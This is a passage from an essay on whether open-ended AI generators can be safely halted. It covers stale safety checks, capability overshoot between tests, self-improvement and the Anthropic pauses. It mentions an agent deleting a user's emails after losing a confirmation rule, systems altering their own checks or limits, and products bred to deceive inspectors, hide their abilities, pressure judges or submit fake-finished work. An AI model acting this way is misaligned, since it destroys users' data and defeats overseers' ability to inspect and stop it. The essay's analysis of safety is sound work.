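Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in this gap. Much of what people value, including love, justice and art, exists because humans do more than maximise their number of descendants. Safety researchers usually worry about the opposite problem, a powerful AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal without questioning it. An agent from an open-ended search might outgrow a bad incentive. This supports the open-ended design only weakly, because nothing ensures that the agent would replace the incentive with something people like.

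Human attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in about 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia failed to control the pest they were brought in for and caused great damage, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The successes involved reshaping one kind of animal under close control, which is roughly what people could do with the product of a halted generator. The failures involved releasing animals into an ecosystem and hoping for a good result. However, breeders have never had to tame an animal smarter than themselves, and a generator's product might be smarter than the people trying to control it.

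Hughes and colleagues, who want to build open-ended systems, treat safety as part of making them work. People can't guide a system whose products they don't understand, and such a system would no longer be open-ended to them. They add that the danger grows when a system acts in the world as well as producing ideas, and that a collection of safe parts may still be unsafe as a whole. This gives developers a practical reason to keep people informed, but it isn't a safeguard, because a generator that people no longer understand keeps running even though it no longer counts as open-ended.

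*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on safety checks that go out of date. It defines a product's risk as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen so far, and calls the product acceptable if the risk is below some limit. If the limit is 0.01, the generator's hundredth agent may have a risk of 0.002 and its five-hundredth a risk of 0.05, so approving the hundredth is little evidence that the five-hundredth is acceptable. Any system that keeps changing can have this problem, but in an open-ended system, later products will eventually be harder to predict than anything the observers could foresee when they made the check.

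An open-ended system can be impossible to approve years ahead and still be easy to check one step at a time. The counting program, for example, is open-ended for an observer who always guesses that the next number will be the same as the last, yet that observer is never off by more than 1. Sheth and colleagues' conclusion that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable is therefore too strong if people keep watching. Other open-ended systems may be surprising at every step, and even a small surprise can be harmful, but the example is a reason to prefer frequent checks to a single approval at the start.

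They also describe a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which a system cannot maximize all three. They don't prove this, but it is plausible, since new things take time to check. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics. A generator that has stopped is at one extreme of this trade-off because it produces nothing new.

### What people could do after a halt

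The case for stopping is that it would limit the product's ability and let people examine the product before deciding whether to go further. A product that has stopped changing is much easier to examine, because inspectors can run the same test twice, change one thing at a time, and ask outsiders to repeat their work. In a generator that keeps running, small changes spread through later generations, and Sheth and colleagues point out that results become hard to reproduce or trace to a cause.

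If a generator stops by default, someone also has to decide to go further. The people who want to continue then have to make the case for it, whereas with a generator that runs by default, people who are worried have to persuade its owners to switch it off.

Stopping makes a generator safer only if the stop is reliable. Sheth and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, a software agent, began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation. The user could not halt it remotely. Some self-improving systems have also altered their own checks or limits. The test and the off switch should therefore be part of a separate program that neither the generator nor its product can change.

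Even if the generator stops reliably, inspecting its product may take a long time. Ecoffet and colleagues compare understanding a newly invented kind of network to neuroscience, which has studied the human brain for generations and is still unfinished. Inspectors could learn a lot from how the product behaves, but they might not be able to rule out rare or hidden behaviour.

Stopping a generator can also reduce safety. Open-ended search can produce varied attacks and accidents for testing other AI systems, and Sheth and colleagues suggest that overseers may have to keep evolving alongside the systems they oversee. A product that never changes may also cope badly when the world changes. These are good reasons to run some open-ended searches, such as a search for ways to trick a customer-service bot, but weaker reasons to keep searching for more capable general AI, because the system being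 tested is then also the source of the danger.

### Overshooting between tests

A generator can only halt when somebody tests its product, and the product's ability may rise a long way between tests. Suppose the tests are four weeks apart. If ability grows by one point a week, the product will be at most four points over the threshold when the run ends. If ability doubles every week, it could be up to 16 times the threshold. With the kind of jump Clune described, there would be no limit on how far the product could exceed the threshold.

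Guarding against lucky passes makes this worse. With the earlier screening test (50 of 100 judges) and retest (200 of 400), a product that truly fools half of all judges would fail at least one about 72 per cent of the time. The generator would then go on to build something stronger, and for safety, stopping too late is worse than stopping too early.

People can reduce the problem by testing more often and by setting a lower threshold for a pause than for success. If the generator paused for inspection whenever a product fooled at least 40 of 100 judges, it would miss the product in the example less than 2 per cent of the time, but people would also have to inspect slightly more than half of the products that truly fool only 40 per cent of judges.

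Sheth and colleagues propose another remedy, limiting how much each product may differ from the one before. This would make jumps smaller, but it could rule out the lucky leaps that open-ended search depends on, such as moving an agent to a completely different obstacle course. No testing schedule removes the risk entirely, so the generator and its products also need to be kept where they can do little harm between tests.

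### Practice at deceiving people

To pass a human-imitation test, a machine has to claim that it is human, make up a life story and conceal what it can do. A generator that keeps the machines that do this best may be selecting for deception.

Playing a character can be harmless when everyone involved knows it is a game. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't become one, and GPT-4.5 played its character because its instructions said so. But its developers had not bred it from thousands of candidates for its success in fooling judges. A system bred that way might have learned to act a part on request, which is fairly harmless, or to tell examiners whatever gets it through, and it would earn the same score either way.

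This matters because the case for stopping relies on inspection. An inspector who wants to know what the product can do, and whether it would misbehave, is in much the same position as the judge. A product with long practice at hiding its strengths would be especially hard to inspect.

The objection seems correct about imitation tests, but it does not count against stopping, since a generator could stop when its AI reaches a target score on freelance projects. That AI might still cheat, for example by submitting work that only looks finished. Open-ended generators have no advantage here, since Clune's competitive worlds can also reward deceit.

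### When the product does the research

Even after the generator stops, its product can be used to build something better. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the general argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would be better than them at designing machines. It could design a still better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

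Even if a generator stops at human-level AI, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher, and its owners could run many copies at once. The AI could improve its own code, or write and launch a new generator with no stopping rule, in which case stopping the first generator would have made very little difference.

Improvement could level off or explode, depending on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If the first redesign raised ability by 10 points and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. If each redesign added as much as the last, there would be no ceiling, and if each added more, progress would speed up with every generation. Nobody knows which case applies to AI. People still direct the most important parts of AI research, so there is little direct evidence about what happens without them.

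In practice, a product needs computing power and access to do research, and its owners can withhold both. But they would then have to apply the stopping rule to the use of the product as well as to the generator. That rule is much harder to keep, because research would be one of the most valuable things the product could do. It is hardest to keep with a self-improving system, because the generator and the product are the same system.

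### A finished goal and an agent that keeps acting

Clune's Turing-test generator halts because it has no other goal, but in *Superintelligence* Bostrom argued that an agent with a limited goal may never regard it as finished. His example is an AI that must make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it could still have miscounted. If a recount would raise its confidence from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent, a gain of about one in a million, it recounts, because its goal gives no weight to anything else. For the same reason, it might then build better counting machines, or make spare paperclips in case some rust.

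Bostrom's argument is about agents that choose actions by their expected results, so it does not apply to an ordinary program. Novelty search, for example, ends when a line of code finds a robot close enough to the exit, and it does not estimate the chance that this check was wrong. But the product might be such an agent, and so might a generator made of AI agents. An agent with the goal of building something that passes the test could keep looking for ways to make the pass more certain, including putting pressure on the judges.

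Designers could penalize the agent for every action. If each penalty were slightly more than a millionth of the value of success, the recount would no longer be worthwhile. They could also tell the agent to stop once it was 95 per cent sure it had succeeded. Bostrom warned that this may not be enough, since a drastic plan can also meet a modest standard, and nothing in the goal rules that plan out.

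Real agents do not behave like Bostrom's ideal one. Some stop too early, and others merely keep checking and tidying their work. Still, this is another reason to have a separate program end the run, regardless of the agent's own assessment of its success.

### Rivals that keep going

If one owner halts a generator, others may leave theirs running. Clune made a similar argument for publishing his idea despite its dangers. He could think of almost no powerful technology that people had not developed soon after they could, so he thought society should know about this one and prepare.

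Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about AI in general. Amodei (2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But he also wants companies to slow down and governments to require it.

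A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, uses illustrative numbers to examine whether Anthropic should stop alone. If the probability that things go well is 80 per cent with Anthropic leading, 60 per cent with a rival leading and 95 per cent with a general slowdown, stopping is the better choice only if it has more than about a 57 per cent chance of bringing about that slowdown. If the probability with Anthropic leading is 65 per cent, the threshold falls to about 14 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far a company trusts itself, which companies judge poorly.

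Häggström (2026) rejects this kind of calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes an agreement between countries. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so its lead alone would not give it enough time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

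An agreement would need a rule that outsiders can check. Lifland sees more promise in a budget that caps the computing power companies use for AI research than in a threshold that blocks models at certain levels of ability. Inspectors can count chips without agreeing on what general intelligence is. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a cap may slow progress less over time.

### Pauses that people choose

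On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two pauses at Anthropic. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

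Amodei proposes that the law require the whole industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives median estimates of how much each measure would delay progress.

| Measure | What stops | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-week training delay** | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| **14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up** | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
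| **60- to 90-day wait** | The same | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The first figure is surprisingly small, probably mainly because research continues while pretraining is paused, so the company has better methods when it resumes. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and all these figures are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

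Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay's value then has to come from what Anthropic does with the time, and six weeks of security work could be worth far more than a three-day delay in dangerous AI.

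Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. If we are six model generations from the point of no return, and no useful work happens during the waits, they would delay us by 84 days. Lifland's figures are lower, presumably because researchers can keep working with older models. Häggström compares the policy to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

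These pauses differ from the halt in Clune's example, which starts when a product reaches a score and has no set end. Anthropic's training delay is meant to last until security and alignment are good enough. That resembles a threshold, though the company itself judges when it has met it. The 14-day wait has a set end, so unless someone extends it, research with the new model begins on the fifteenth day even if the inspectors have found something they don't understand. But the wait delays the use of the finished product in research, which a halt in the generator does not do.

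### Should AI build its successors unaided?

Many people who disagree about pauses agree that AI models shouldn't build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei places this at the far end of a range of self-improvement that starts with AI helping to write code for filtering data, as it has for years. He says that AI can't reach the far end yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow it. Häggström and Lifland would draw the line much earlier.

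Richard Socher, who runs Clune's company Recursive Superintelligence, is less worried. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* that Socher thinks self-improving AI won't end in an apocalypse, partly because of capitalism. Socher dismisses "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios that are sometimes now disguised as research".

The appeal to capitalism has some merit. Customers avoid products they can't trust, and companies that cause harm can lose sales and lawsuits. Amodei, who is far more worried than Socher, also relies on market forces. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he accepts that competition also pushes companies to cut corners, and the fear of falling behind also comes from the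 market. Socher also has a large financial interest in the answer, because he heads a company valued at $4.65 billion for its plan to build such AI.

Market pressure is least useful against the kind of accident Clune described. Customers can punish a company for a bad product only after it goes on sale, and a generator that makes its jump overnight on the company's own computers has no customers yet.
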